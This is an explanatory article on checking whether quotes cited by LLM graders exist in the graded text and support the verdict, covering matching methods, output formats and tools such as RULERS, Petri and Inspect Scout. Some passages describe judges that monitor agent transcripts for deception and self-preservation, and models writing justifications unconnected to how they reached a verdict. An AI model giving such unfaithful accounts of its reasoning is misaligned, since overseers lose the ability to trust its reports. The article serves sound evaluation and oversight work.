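# Checking that evidence quoted by AI graders exists and supports the verdict

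## What a grader's quoted evidence can and cannot show

An AI grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model that judges a text against stated criteria. Teachers have begun to try AI graders on student work, and benchmark builders use them to score other models' answers. The criteria come from a rubric, a tool of educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric in this setting as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. In the most finely divided rubrics, each criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition. Physicians wrote 48,562 of these for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The grader reads the text, which may be an essay, an answer or a transcript, and returns a verdict on each criterion, such as pass or fail.

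To check a verdict given without evidence, a person has to reread the whole text with the criterion in mind, and an answer in a German law exam runs to many pages. Developers therefore ask the grader to copy out the passage behind each verdict, called the evidence span, so that a person need only read that passage. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, proposes a quote for every credit a law student earns, so that both examiner and candidate have something to check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, make a similar case for AI-written medical answers. A busy clinician given a citation to a whole guideline has to search it, but can verify an exact quote next to the claim on the spot. They also warn that readers tend to treat the mere presence of a citation as proof. A quote beside a verdict may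 well have the same effect, in which case a bad quote is worse than no quote.

Requiring AI graders to quote evidence grew out of two older lines of work. In the automated scoring of essays and other student answers, some systems tie a score to particular parts of the response. One of them, AutoScore, extracts the parts relevant to the rubric before it assigns a score, but does not check the extracts word for word. Research on citations in AI-written answers added exact quotation. As Zhang and colleagues recount, systems from 2021 and 2022 credited an answer to documents or passages, and Menick and colleagues tied each claim to a verbatim quote in 2022. In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues published a framework for judging attribution, meaning whether a cited source supports a statement, and Gao and colleagues automated a similar judgement. Graders that must quote are more recent. One of them,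 RULERS (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*), checks the quotes by program. Findings about citations do not necessarily apply to graders, because a system writing an answer can reword its own sentence to fit a quote from an outside source, whereas a grader works with a criterion that someone else fixed.

### One answer, two bad quotes

Suppose a user asks how to reset a phone, and the graded text is this:

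> A factory reset erases all local files. You do **not** need to back up first if your photos are synced.

The criterion requires the answer to tell the user to back up before resetting. The correct verdict is fail, because the answer never does this and tells some users they can skip the backup.

Two graders each wrongly return a pass. The first quotes "You need to back up first", which is not in the text. The second quotes "A factory reset erases all local files", which is in the text word for word but is not evidence about backups.

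Four questions sort out cases like these:

1. Does the span exist in the graded text?
2. Does it support the verdict?
3. Does the rest of the text contradict it?
4. Did the verdict depend on it?

The four questions are ordered from least to most work to answer. A string search can settle the first. The second requires reading one passage, the third requires reading the whole text, and the fourth requires running the grader again with something changed. A yes to the first question doesn't make the others unnecessary.

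### Does the span exist?

A quote check is a mechanical test of whether the cited span occurs in the graded text. It catches the first grader's quote because the text has "do not" between "You" and "need". This is misquoted evidence, which alters the wording of a real passage, and here the change reverses the meaning. Fabricated evidence matches no passage in the text. An example would be the quote "Copy your photos to a computer before you begin". Wrongly located evidence consists of real words attributed to the wrong place. For example, if the user had written "I was told to back up first", a grader might quote that remark as part of the answer. This mistake is easy to make in a long transcript with several speakers, and it is serious because the criterion usually concerns only one of them.

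When a check finds a problem, it flags the verdict for human review. Some flags are false alarms, raised on sound items. In the raw text of the backup answer, for example, "not" has asterisks around it to make it bold. If a grader quotes "You do not need to back up first" without the asterisks, the quote is faithful, but an exact search fails. The usual remedy is normalisation, which removes differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation before comparing the two strings. Too much tolerance causes misses, which are faulty items that get through. A check that lets a quote skip words would pass "You need to back up first", because all six words occur in the answer in that order.

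*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) used a grader to decide whether AI-written answers breached clauses of Russian professional codes. The study then searched the answers for the quotes behind 1,343 findings that an answer had done something a clause forbids. An exact search missed 288 quotes that differed from the answer only in formatting. Another 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 did not occur in the answer at all.

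Even a fabricated quote does not prove the verdict wrong, because a grader can reach the right decision and still misquote the evidence. Nagl treats an invalid quote as the grading system's error, never the candidate's. It should lead to a second run, an abstention or a review by the examiner, and the candidate should not lose points for it.

### Does it support the verdict?

Suppose a third AI grader passes the backup answer and quotes "need to back up first". Those five words appear in the text, in order and unaltered, so even the strictest quote check accepts them. But they come from the middle of a sentence that denies the need to back up. A quote is out of context when its words are genuine but the surrounding text gives them a different meaning from the one the grader relies on. Nagl points out that the same problem arises in law exams, where a candidate may state a rule only to reject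 it.

A support check tests whether the quoted span, if genuine, justifies the verdict. The usual standard is entailment, which means that anyone who accepts the span must also accept the verdict. The second grader's quote fails this standard because a reader can accept that a reset erases all local files without accepting that the answer tells the user to back up. The same sentence could appear in an answer that calls backups a waste of time. The quote is irrelevant evidence, but it looks relevant because losing all local files is an excellent reason to make a backup, and a helpful reader supplies the missing advice without noticing.

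Insufficient evidence is relevant to the criterion but covers only part of it. If the criterion required advice to back up both photos and contacts, the quote "Back up your photos first" would support only the part about photos.

A quote can be real without fully supporting the claim it is attached to, and the clearest figures on this come from models that write answers. Zhang and colleagues put 222 synthetic clinical questions to fourteen models, each of which had to attach exact quotes from medical guidelines to its claims. A language model then rated the quotes as supporting a claim fully, partially or not at all, or as contradicting it. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and at least partially supported 97.7%. When the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read for better quotes, the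 share with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims therefore had full support in the source, but the model had quoted too little of it.

The gap could be smaller for graders, because a yes-or-no criterion covers one thing while a clinical sentence often covers several. But claim length explained only part of the shortfall in that study. A grader that quotes perfectly could still have a large gap, and the quote check would not reveal it.

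### Does the rest of the text contradict it?

A longer answer to the same user opens with "Back up your phone before you reset it", gives a page of instructions, and closes with "Ignore the advice about backups, since the reset keeps your files". A grader passes it and quotes the opening sentence. The quote exists and, read alone, entails the verdict. But the closing line is counter-evidence, a passage of the graded text that counts against the verdict, and a quote that omits it is one-sided evidence.

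This differs from quoting out of context, because the opening sentence means what it appears to mean. The problem is that the closing line, a page later, withdraws the advice. Whether that overturns the pass depends partly on whether the rubric's author wants to credit advice that is later withdrawn, but a reviewer who sees only the quote can't raise the question. The same limit applies to an automatic support check that receives only a claim and its quotes, like the one Zhang and colleagues use. That design suits their purpose, which was to find out whether the quotes suffice by themselves, but it can't find counter-evidence in text it doesn't receive.

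Showing the grader all the evidence does not fully solve the problem either. In one condition of *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list available. In most cases where a model ruled one way despite evidence on both sides, it had already listed the counter-evidence, so an overlooked passage is unlikely to explain those verdicts. This result applies only to models told to make such a list, and the models themselves decided which evidence counted as opposing.

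### Did the verdict depend on it?

A quote can pass all three tests without having influenced the decision. Suppose a grader passes every long, polite answer and then looks for a sentence to cite. When the answer happens to contain good advice about backups, the output is indistinguishable from a careful grader's. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls an explanation rationalised when it persuades human readers but cites features that did not cause the decision. It looks for this by holding the texts fixed and changing something that is not evidence, such as a label giving the supposed origin of a summary. If the ranking or the explanation changes with the label, the label had an influence, which the explanation may not mention.

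A model can write a fluent justification for a verdict that the justification played no part in reaching. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports a test on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill in text around words already in place. The experimenters fixed a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the correct one. In 37% the model defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% with invented facts. Most graders, unlike LLaDA, write from left to right, and another language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about graders in general.

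Anichkov and colleagues tested an actual grader whose prompt included two fields describing how the task threatened the clause at issue. Removing the fields moved a net 6% of 700 paired verdicts toward "no violation", while rerunning the unchanged prompt moved none. Quotes from the graded answer could not have revealed this influence, because it came from the grader's prompt. Including the fields did not reduce the grader's agreement with human labels. On 1,200 human-labelled items, the two versions disagreed on 83, and the human label matched the version with the fields on 60 of these and the version without them on 17. The annotators had seen the same fields, which may account for some of that difference.

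A no to the fourth question, unlike a no to the others, therefore doesn't cast doubt on a verdict that a person has checked. If the person has read the text and found that the quoted span supports the verdict and nothing contradicts it, the verdict is correct whatever caused it. Whether the verdict depended on the span matters for texts that nobody will read. For example, a grader that favors long answers will be right as long as the long answers are the good ones, but nobody will be able to tell from its quotes when that changes.

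### Verdicts with nothing to quote

All of this assumes that there is a passage to cite. Suppose the backup answer were instead "A factory reset erases all local files. Open Settings and choose Reset." The verdict would still be fail, but the reason would now be that the advice is missing, and no sentence in the answer shows the omission.

The difficulty is logical, and a better prompt will not remove it. One passage can show that a text contains a piece of advice, but showing that the advice is missing requires ruling out every passage. The only complete evidence is then the whole text, which removes the saving that made quotation attractive. Absence can also justify a pass. For the criterion "the answer does not reveal the client's name", a passing answer has nothing to quote. The third question has the same structure, since "nothing contradicts this" is also a claim about every other passage.

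In professional ethics, a violation often consists of leaving something out. Anichkov and colleagues give the example of a client statement that lumps together items the code requires to be listed separately. A grader can quote the lump sum but not the missing list. They told their grader to return a verbatim span "wherever one is extractable", which allows for violations that have no text to quote.

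They also wrote a rule for answers that break off before the end. The grader could still report that something was present, because the passage was there, but it was supposed to return "unclear" rather than report that something was absent, because the missing part might have contained it. A later audit found that the grader had not followed this rule. Of 9,450 verdicts, 126 were based on truncated answers, and 123 of those asserted an absence on at least one of the three points being judged.

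Splitting a rubric into small criteria may make omissions harder to catch. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that on tasks where completeness matters, a grader with a detailed rubric and a view of the whole did better than graders that took one criterion at a time, because fine division can hide what is missing overall. When the verdict is an omission, Nagl asks for a reason in place of a quote. A reason such as "the answer goes straight from the warning to the menu steps" shows a reviewer where the missing advice should have been. But a string search can't confirm that reason, so the reviewer still has to read the text.

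## Getting the grader to return evidence that can be checked

How much a program can check depends on the form in which the grader returns its evidence. The second sentence of the backup answer reads "You do **not** need to back up first if your photos are synced." A grader can cite that sentence in at least five ways.

| Format | What the grader returns | Errors the format makes impossible |
|---|---|---|
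| Free quotation | the words | none |
| Sentence number with a quote | 2, and the words | none, but a program can catch fabricated and wrongly located quotes |
| Character offsets | 40 and 103 | fabricated or altered wording |
| Numbered passages | 2 | fabricated, altered or clipped wording |
| Restricted decoding | the words, under a constraint | fabricated or altered wording |

Free quotation is the easiest kind of evidence to ask for, and strong models copy text fairly accurately, as Claude Opus 5 did in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues. But if the same words occur twice in a long transcript, the quote alone doesn't show which occurrence the grader meant.

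In the second format, software numbers the sentences before grading, and the grader returns both a sentence number and the quoted words. A program can then check whether the words appear in that sentence. For example, a grader might return the number 1 with the words "need to back up first" when those words are in a different sentence. Sentence 1 and the words both exist, but the program can flag that they don't match.

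With character offsets, the grader gives only a start and an end, and software extracts the text between them, so the quote is always real text. However, language models read text in chunks called tokens, which usually span several characters, and they are poor at counting characters. A small error can change the meaning. If a grader aimed at `You do **not** need to back up first` but started 15 characters late, the software would return `need to back up first`.

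If the sentences in the graded text are numbered, the grader can identify its evidence without counting. It returns a sentence's number, and software copies out the whole sentence. The AI company Anthropic has offered a citation feature of this kind in its API since January 2025. The feature splits a plain-text document into sentences and takes the cited text from the document itself. A developer can supply the graded text as the document. A wrong number is still a danger because it also produces a genuine sentence from the text.

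A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Restricted decoding rules out any token that would not continue a string in the source. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, used this method to guarantee verbatim quotes. In the backup answer, only "do" can follow "You", so a grader under this constraint could not write "You need to back up first". It could still write "need to back up first", because those words appear together in the answer. The method also requires control over the token probabilities, which developers have when they run a model themselves but usually not through a commercial API. Many APIs can restrict output to a fixed schema, though, and a schema that lists the valid sentence numbers stops the grader from returning one that doesn't exist.

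The last three formats guarantee real wording, but they also remove a warning sign. In TenetBench, a text search found the 85 quotes that did not occur in the answers. If that grader had returned sentence numbers instead, all 85 findings would have come with real text and passed a quote check. Some of those passages might have been good evidence, but others would probably have been only the closest sentence available.

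For grading, a sentence number with a quote is usually better because many errors stay visible. The reviewer should see the complete sentence with the quoted words marked, so they can immediately tell if the quote was clipped.

### How RULERS ties a score to quotes

RULERS pairs a quote with a sentence number. Hong and colleagues published it in January 2026 and later revised it. The two versions differ in their evidence rules and results.

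RULERS first locks the rubric. A language model rewrites it as a fixed specification with three or four traits, such as organization or language, and a checklist of 20 items. The grader rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The specification also defines what evidence the grader must give. RULERS then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and puts it in every grading prompt, so every essay is graded against the same wording. The paper acknowledges that locking does not fix a bad specification.

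Next, software splits the essay into numbered paragraphs and numbered sentences, with the sentences forming the "sentence bank". The grader rates the checklist and supplies quotes, each of which must be copied verbatim from the sentence it cites, including any mistakes. One essay in the paper begins "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys", and a grader that corrected the spelling when quoting it would fail the check.

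Many criteria concern more than one sentence, so the revised version gives each checklist item one of four evidence types.

| Evidence type | Typical criterion | What the grader supplies | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quote | states a clear position | a quote from one sentence | the quote is in the cited sentence |
| Span level | explains how evidence supports the position | a paragraph-level span with a supporting quote | the support is in the cited paragraph |
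| Global diagnostic | keeps an overall focus | a short statement about the whole text, with supporting passages | each passage is in the unit it cites |
| Weakly groundable | is readable enough for the task | a decision with lower confidence, or a flag for human review | no quote, so failure to quote does not count as an error |

For a global diagnostic, the program checks that the cited passages appear in the text, but not the statement they are supposed to support. In the paper's worked example, the grader calls an essay's progression formulaic and cites two phrases, "for a few different reasons" and "In conclusion, I strongly encourage you to join". Both are in the essay, but a reader has to judge whether they make the progression formulaic.

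The weakly groundable type is for criteria that no short quote can justify. The grader may flag these criteria for review but doesn't have to. In the worked example, it gives readability a 1, lowers its confidence and does not recommend review.

The evidence type an item gets depends partly on chance. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o compile each rubric three times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the number of items of each type. For two of the four datasets, those figures imply that one run classed all 20 items as local quotes, while the other two classed only six to eight that way. The same rubric might therefore require a single-sentence quote for coherence in one run and a paragraph in another. On one of these datasets, two runs each marked three items as weakly groundable and the third marked none. A developer who locks a rubric should check the evidence types by hand first,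 because locking keeps whatever types that run assigned.

After grading, RULERS turns the checklist into a score for each trait. It expresses the average rating as a fraction *m* of the maximum and computes

score = round(1 + (S − 1) × m),

where S is the top of the scale. On a six-point scale, five items rated 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 earn 8 of 10 possible points, so *m* is 0.8 and the score is 5. The January version then applies an evidence gate. If too few quotes pass the check, the score cannot enter the range that counts as high. If that range started at 5, this trait would drop to 4. The published code, LabRAI's *Rulers*, asks by default for two quotes for essays and one for short summaries.

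The gate penalizes the student for the grader's copying errors, which Nagl's rule for law exams forbids. Hong and colleagues concede that strict matching can reject valid quotes because of formatting, which lowers scores. The gate is also one-sided, since a grader can give a low score without any valid quote. Flagging failed matches for review would use the same information without changing the student's score.

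The last step, calibration, adjusts the scores to the human scale using up to 200 texts scored by people. In the worked example, its inputs include essay length, so part of the final score may come from something that can't be quoted.

RULERS also has an audit measure, the share of evidence items that pass the rule for their type, but the paper reports no value for it on any dataset. The only count comes from the worked example, where all eight items passed. Even there, an item passed without supporting the verdict. For the criterion "Orders reasons in a coherent progression", the grader quotes a sentence saying that people should join "for a few different reasons". The sentence is in the right paragraph and passes, but it only introduces the reasons and doesn't show how they are ordered.

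### Do the quotes make scores more accurate?

Hong and colleagues tested this by removing the evidence component and measuring how well the scores still agreed with human scores. They used quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure for essay scoring:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O / Σ(i − j)²E

Here *i* is the human score and *j* is the grader's score. For each pair of scores, O is the number of texts that received that pair, and E is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The sums run over all pairs. Because the difference is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

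The results below are from the revised version, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. ASAP 2.0 contains argumentative essays by students, SummHF contains summaries, DREsS contains essays by learners of English, and WebNLG contains short texts generated from data.

| Dataset | Kappa with evidence | Kappa without | Fall | Standard error of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
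| SummHF | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| DREsS | 0.529 | 0.509 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| WebNLG | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.053 | 0.029 |

The standard error estimates how much kappa would typically vary with a different sample of texts. The fall is clearly larger than this variation only on ASAP 2.0, which has 7,421 test essays. It is smaller than the standard error on SummHF, about equal to it on DREsS, and a little under twice as large on WebNLG. These ratios somewhat overstate the evidence because they ignore the sampling error in the second kappa. If the two errors were independent and of similar size, the fall would be about three standard errors of the difference on ASAP 2.0 and between 0.6 and 1.3 on the others. But both versions graded the same texts, so they share some errors, which partly cancel. The evidence on the smaller datasets may therefore be stronger than this, but we can't tell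 how much stronger from these figures.

All four changes are falls, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the January version is a reason for caution about their size. In that version, disabling the evidence check and the gate lowered kappa by 0.037 on ASAP 2.0, 0.009 on SummHF and 0.051 on DREsS. Of these three datasets, DREsS had the largest fall in January but has the smallest in the revision. The January paper attributed the large fall to the need for language learners' scores to rest on observable errors, an explanation that now looks weaker. Removing calibration had a far larger effect in the January version, cutting kappa on ASAP 2.0 from 0.728 to 0.264.

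Quotes also use more tokens, which API providers charge for. The most useful comparison is CheckEval, another checklist method, which doesn't require verbatim quotes.

| Dataset | Tokens per text, one overall score | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1,421 | 1,255 | 4,812 |
| SummHF | 1,533 | 1,026 | 3,440 |
| DREsS | 1,048 | 1,071 | 3,592 |
| WebNLG | 486 | 752 | 1,869 |

RULERS uses 2.5 to 3.8 times as many tokens as CheckEval. Some of the extra tokens go to quotes, and others go to an outline of each paragraph and a reason why each trait score isn't one level higher or lower. Whether the extra tokens improve accuracy depends on the task. With 200 texts for calibration, RULERS scored 0.708 on ASAP 2.0 and CheckEval scored 0.546, but on SummHF their scores were nearly equal, at 0.398 and 0.389.

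Quotes are worth paying for mainly because a person can check them, a benefit that kappa doesn't measure. A gain of two or three hundredths in kappa would be a weak reason to triple the token bill.

### Evidence before or after the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so a quote that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. Asking for the quote first makes it possible, though not certain, that the quote will influence the verdict.

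Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one AI model puts another through a test scenario and a third, the judge, scores the transcript. By default, the judge scored 36 dimensions, including deceiving the user and self-preservation, and transcripts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens. The judge first extracts highlights and quotes from the transcript, then uses them in a second stage to write its summary and justifications.

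Anthropic reports that this produced more accurate and useful explanations than direct summarization, and that the judge invented far fewer details about the transcript. The claim is plausible, but it is a qualitative impression without an error rate. It also concerns the explanations rather than the scores, and a judge could describe a transcript more accurately and still give it the same score.

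The RULERS prompt asks for the checklist ratings before the evidence, and in the worked example each decision comes before its quote. The ablation above therefore doesn't show whether evidence should come first.

In AutoScore, the model that scores the extracted parts never sees the rest of the text. This makes the score depend on the extracts, but the model can't consider anything the extraction missed. In the revised comparison by Hong and colleagues, AutoScore did much worse on SummHF than a single prompt asking for one overall score, with a kappa of 0.066 against 0.366. In the January version, AutoScore was slightly ahead, at 0.288 against 0.260. Because the results changed so much between versions, they don't show whether hiding the full text is a mistake.

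Asking for evidence before the verdict can bias the verdict. A grader that has just written "need to back up first" has given a reason for a pass and none against it. Asking for passages on both sides before the verdict should help, though the models in *Cherry-pick Override* often listed the counter-evidence and then gave a verdict that contradicted it.

Many current models also write out private reasoning before they answer. A grader may reach its verdict during that reasoning, and then the order of the visible fields makes little difference. Putting the evidence before the verdict is still a sensible default because it has no drawback, but only an experiment on the grader can show whether the verdict depends on the evidence.

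### How transcript tools link findings to passages

Researchers who study how AI agents behave have the same problem as examiners, but with longer texts. Their tools mostly use numbered passages, usually whole messages.

One such tool, Inspect Scout, labels the messages M1, M2 and so on, and its default prompt tells the grader to mention these labels in its explanation (Meridian Labs, *LLM Scanner*). The answer goes on the last line, after the explanation. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbor's WiFi. The grader first explains that the assistant refused in M2, and then the grader answers "yes". Inspect Scout also has a function that turns each label into a link to the original message (Meridian Labs, *Scanner Tools*).

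The link takes a reviewer to the right message, but there is no quote to compare with it. This hardly matters for the WiFi example, because M2 is two sentences long. But an agent's message can run to pages, so the reviewer has to guess which sentence the grader relied on. A developer can use Scout's option for structured answers to ask for a quote as well. The order of the fields matters. In one example in the *LLM Scanner* documentation, the category of the problem comes before the reason for it, so a model that fills in the fields in order will classify first and explain afterwards.

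When a transcript is too long for the grader's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, Scout splits it into segments and grades each one separately. The numbering continues from one segment to the next, so the links stay correct. For a yes-or-no question, the example in *Scanner Tools* uses a rule that gives an overall "yes" if the answer for any segment is "yes". That works for "did the agent ever delete a file?", since one deletion is enough, but it fails for advice that the text later withdraws. If "Back up your phone before you reset it" is in the first segment and "Ignore the advice about backups" is in the last, no grader sees both passages, so the first segment passes and the rule keeps that result. Scout also lets another model combine the segment results, but that model works from the answers and explanations, so it will catch the conflict only if the grader of the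 last segment mentioned the withdrawal.

Docent, a similar tool from Transluce, lets the developer require the grader to cite specific parts of the transcript in individual text fields. The web interface turns these citations into links. In the documentation's example, the description of each issue needs citations, but its severity and the overall score don't. A reviewer can therefore follow the links to check what happened, but can't trace why the grader rated an issue's severity "high" rather than "medium".

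Anthropic has passed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The older documentation lists specific quotes as part of the judge's output, and Anthropic's *Scorers* adds that the judge reads transcripts marked up in XML, a format with labelled sections, to make extracting citations more reliable. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge justifies each score from 1 to 10 by citing specific messages, and the viewer links to them.

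These links seem to save time. Anthropic says that highlighting the judge's citations in the viewer "dramatically sped up" the reading of transcripts. But a reviewer who jumps from one highlight to the next can miss passages the judge left out.

### An output format for the backup example

An output format for a rubric grader can combine the useful parts of these designs: numbered sentences, short quotes, evidence before the verdict and a place for counter-evidence. For the original backup answer, a correct output would look like this:

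```json
{
  "criterion": "tells the user to back up before resetting",
  "for_pass": "no quotable evidence",
  "for_fail": [
    {
      "sentence": 2,
      "quote": "You do **not** need to back up first if your photos are synced."
    }
  ],
  "reason": "Neither sentence advises a backup, and sentence 2 tells some users to skip it.",
  "verdict": "fail"
}
```

The grader collects passages for a pass and passages for a fail in separate fields, then gives its verdict. Whichever field opposes the verdict holds the counter-evidence, so no field can be named "counter-evidence" in advance. Here that field is `for_pass`, and the grader reports that it found nothing to put there.

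The longer answer recommends a backup in its first sentence and withdraws the advice in its last, so the grader would fill both fields. If the grader returned a pass, software would flag the verdict because `for_fail` was not empty, and the reviewer would see both sentences side by side.

If the answer were only "A factory reset erases all local files. Open Settings and choose Reset", both fields would contain "no quotable evidence", and the reason would have to explain what is missing. This explicit value is better than an empty list, which could also mean that the grader skipped the field. In March, Meridian Labs (2026) added a comparable option to Inspect Scout, so a grader choosing among labels can answer "NONE" if no label applies.

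Without such a value, the format can lead the grader to return bad evidence. The RULERS prompt requires an exact number of quotes for each trait and instructs the grader to lower its confidence rather than invent support. A grader that needs two quotes but has found only one good one must still supply a second.

The opposite danger is that the grader reports "no quotable evidence" when it should supply a quote. The rubric's author can prevent this by marking in advance which verdict on each criterion needs a quote. The backup criterion requires something to be present, so a pass needs a quote, and software can reject a pass without one. "The answer does not reveal the client's name" requires something to be absent, so a fail needs a quote.

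The output has no field for "needs human review" either. Software can set that flag from the other fields, using the same rules for every text. In the RULERS example, the grader made the recommendation itself, and it recommended no review for the one criterion it had no quote for.

An "other concerns" field may also be worth adding. Anthropic found that Petri's judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the rubric, apparently because something else in it deserved attention. Extra dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes improved the scoring, since the judge could record the observation there. This evidence is anecdotal, but the field is easy to add and might keep a complaint about tone out of the evidence on backups.

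With this format, a program can reject the faulty pass that quotes "You need to back up first", because those words are in neither sentence. The program accepts the clipped quote "need to back up first", but the reviewer sees it inside the full sentence, next to the word "not". The program also accepts the line about erased files, and nothing in the format shows that it is irrelevant.

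## Testing whether the quote is in the text

A quote check has to accept a quote that lacks the asterisks around "not" and reject one that lacks the word itself. No single search does both well, so a good check works in steps, from the strictest search to the loosest:

1. Search the graded text for the quote exactly as the grader returned it.
2. If there is no match, normalise both strings and search again.
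3. If the quote contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for the pieces in order.
4. If there is still no match, find the passage most similar to the quote.
5. Compare the quote with the source word by word, and flag any difference that could change the meaning.

The later searches find more of the faithful quotes but also accept more bad ones, so the program should record which step found each match. For every quote, it should also keep the grader's wording, where the match starts and ends in the original text, and how many places the quote matches. It should add the words that the ellipsis skipped for a step 3 match, the similarity score for step 4, and the words that differ for step 5.

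Totals can't replace a record for each quote. The worked example by Hong and colleagues gives the number of sentence quotes as four in one summary and two in another, and without those records a reader can't tell which is right.

### Exact search

An exact search tests whether the quote is a substring of the graded text, meaning an unbroken stretch of it. A quote can pass this test and still reverse the text's meaning. For example, "able to restore your photos" is a substring of "You will be unable to restore your photos". Requiring each match to begin and end at the edge of a word prevents matches like this one.

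The program also has to search the right text. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) used a language model to collect facts about plants and animals, with a quote for each. An exact search verified 90.12% of 5,427,588 quotes. Leaving out one category of fact raised this to 93.49%. In the other low-scoring categories, the paper attributes the failures mainly to the check rather than the model. Some quotes came from a part of the record that the search didn't cover. Others didn't match because the database stored the text as JSON, which puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside a string.

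Agent transcripts often come as JSON. The program should decode the text first and search the same version that the grader read. It can store a hash of that version so that a later reviewer can confirm nobody has edited it.

### Normalisation

Each normalisation step removes a harmless kind of difference, and each can also erase a difference that matters.

| Step | What it makes equal | What it can hide |
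|---|---|---|
| Unify Unicode forms | "file" with and without a joined "fi" | 10² becomes 102 |
| Unify quotation marks and dashes | curly and straight marks | little, unless a later step takes a minus sign for a list bullet |
| Unify spaces | a line break and a space | if the step deletes all spaces, "not able" becomes "notable" |
| Remove markdown | `**not**` and "not" | `~~Back up first~~` is crossed-out text, and becomes plain advice |
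| Ignore case | "You" and "you" | 5 mW and 5 MW, which differ by a factor of a billion |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, often has several codes for what a reader would treat as the same text. A standard conversion called NFKC merges them, which also turns 10² into 102. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which compared model output with the text of known books, applied NFKC, removed the underscores that mark italics and deliberately did little else. The same steps are a sensible starting point for graded text, along with a separate conversion for quotation marks and dashes, because NFKC leaves most of them unchanged.

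*ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, found that faithful quotes regularly failed an exact search because PDF text extraction had split words with hyphens or stray spaces. Its matcher normalises both the quote and the source text and, as a last resort, deletes all spaces. If a grader's quote matches only after all spaces are deleted, a reviewer should check it.

Normalisation recovers more quotes for some models than for others. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 44.8% of its quotes exactly, and normalisation recovered another 23.9%. Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% exactly, and normalisation recovered the other 0.5%. Both models were writing answers rather than grading them. The grader in TenetBench was closer to Haiku, as normalising the markdown recovered 21% of its quotes.

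The program should search the normalised text but show the reviewer the original. In the backup answer, "You do not need to back up first" occupies positions 40 to 72 once the asterisks are removed, but 40 to 76 in the original. A program that applied the normalised positions to the original would cut the quote short and show the reviewer `You do **not** need to back up f`.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs* by storing the source position of every normalised character, so any match can be traced to the exact stretch of original text. PDF files store text in chunks, and highlighting every chunk that a match touched would have added an average of 63 characters that weren't in the quote.

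### Quotes with an ellipsis

Graders sometimes shorten a quote with an ellipsis. Zhang and colleagues accept such a quote if its pieces occur in the source in the same order. They ignore pieces of fewer than ten characters and require at least two longer ones.

This rule rejects "You … need to back up first", because "You" is too short to count and only one piece remains. But it accepts "A factory reset erases all local files. You … need to back up first", even though the ellipsis replaces "do not", because both pieces are long enough and occur in the right order.

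Limiting how much text an ellipsis may skip would help against quotes that join two distant sentences into a claim found in neither, but it wouldn't help here, where the gap is only two words. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a scientific paper is new, treats the pieces of a quote as close together if no gap exceeds 300 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which is most of a page. For graded answers, a safer rule is to require both pieces to come from one sentence or two neighbouring ones, and to show the reviewer the skipped words.

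Under the ten-character rule, the program never searches for the short pieces of a quote, so a grader could put a short invented word between two ellipses and the quote would still pass.

### Approximate matching

If the first three steps fail, the program can look for the passage *p* that most resembles the quote *q*. Three measures of similarity are common. In each formula, |q| and |p| are the lengths of the quote and the passage, in characters or words.

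The edit distance *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the longer length gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

edit similarity = 1 − d / max(|q|, |p|)

The longest common subsequence, or LCS, is the longest series of words that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed:

LCS similarity = LCS / max(|q|, |p|)

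The third measure comes with the programming language Python, in a module named difflib. It adds up the lengths of the matching stretches, *M*, and compares them with the combined length:

matching ratio = 2M / (|q| + |p|)

The misquote "You need to back up first" scores high on all of them. Inserting seven characters turns it into the true clause, "You do not need to back up first", which has 32 characters without its asterisks, so the edit similarity is 1 − 7/32, or 0.78. But a program that searches for the best match isn't limited to that clause.

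| Measure | Against the true clause | Against the best-scoring passage |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity, in characters | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| LCS similarity, in words | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Matching ratio, in words | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Share of the quote's words found in order | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.92 comes from comparing the quote with the passage "not need to back up first". The quote has "You" where the passage has "not", and the two words share a middle letter, so only two of the 25 characters differ. Even a threshold of 0.9 would accept this quote, which reverses the meaning of the text.

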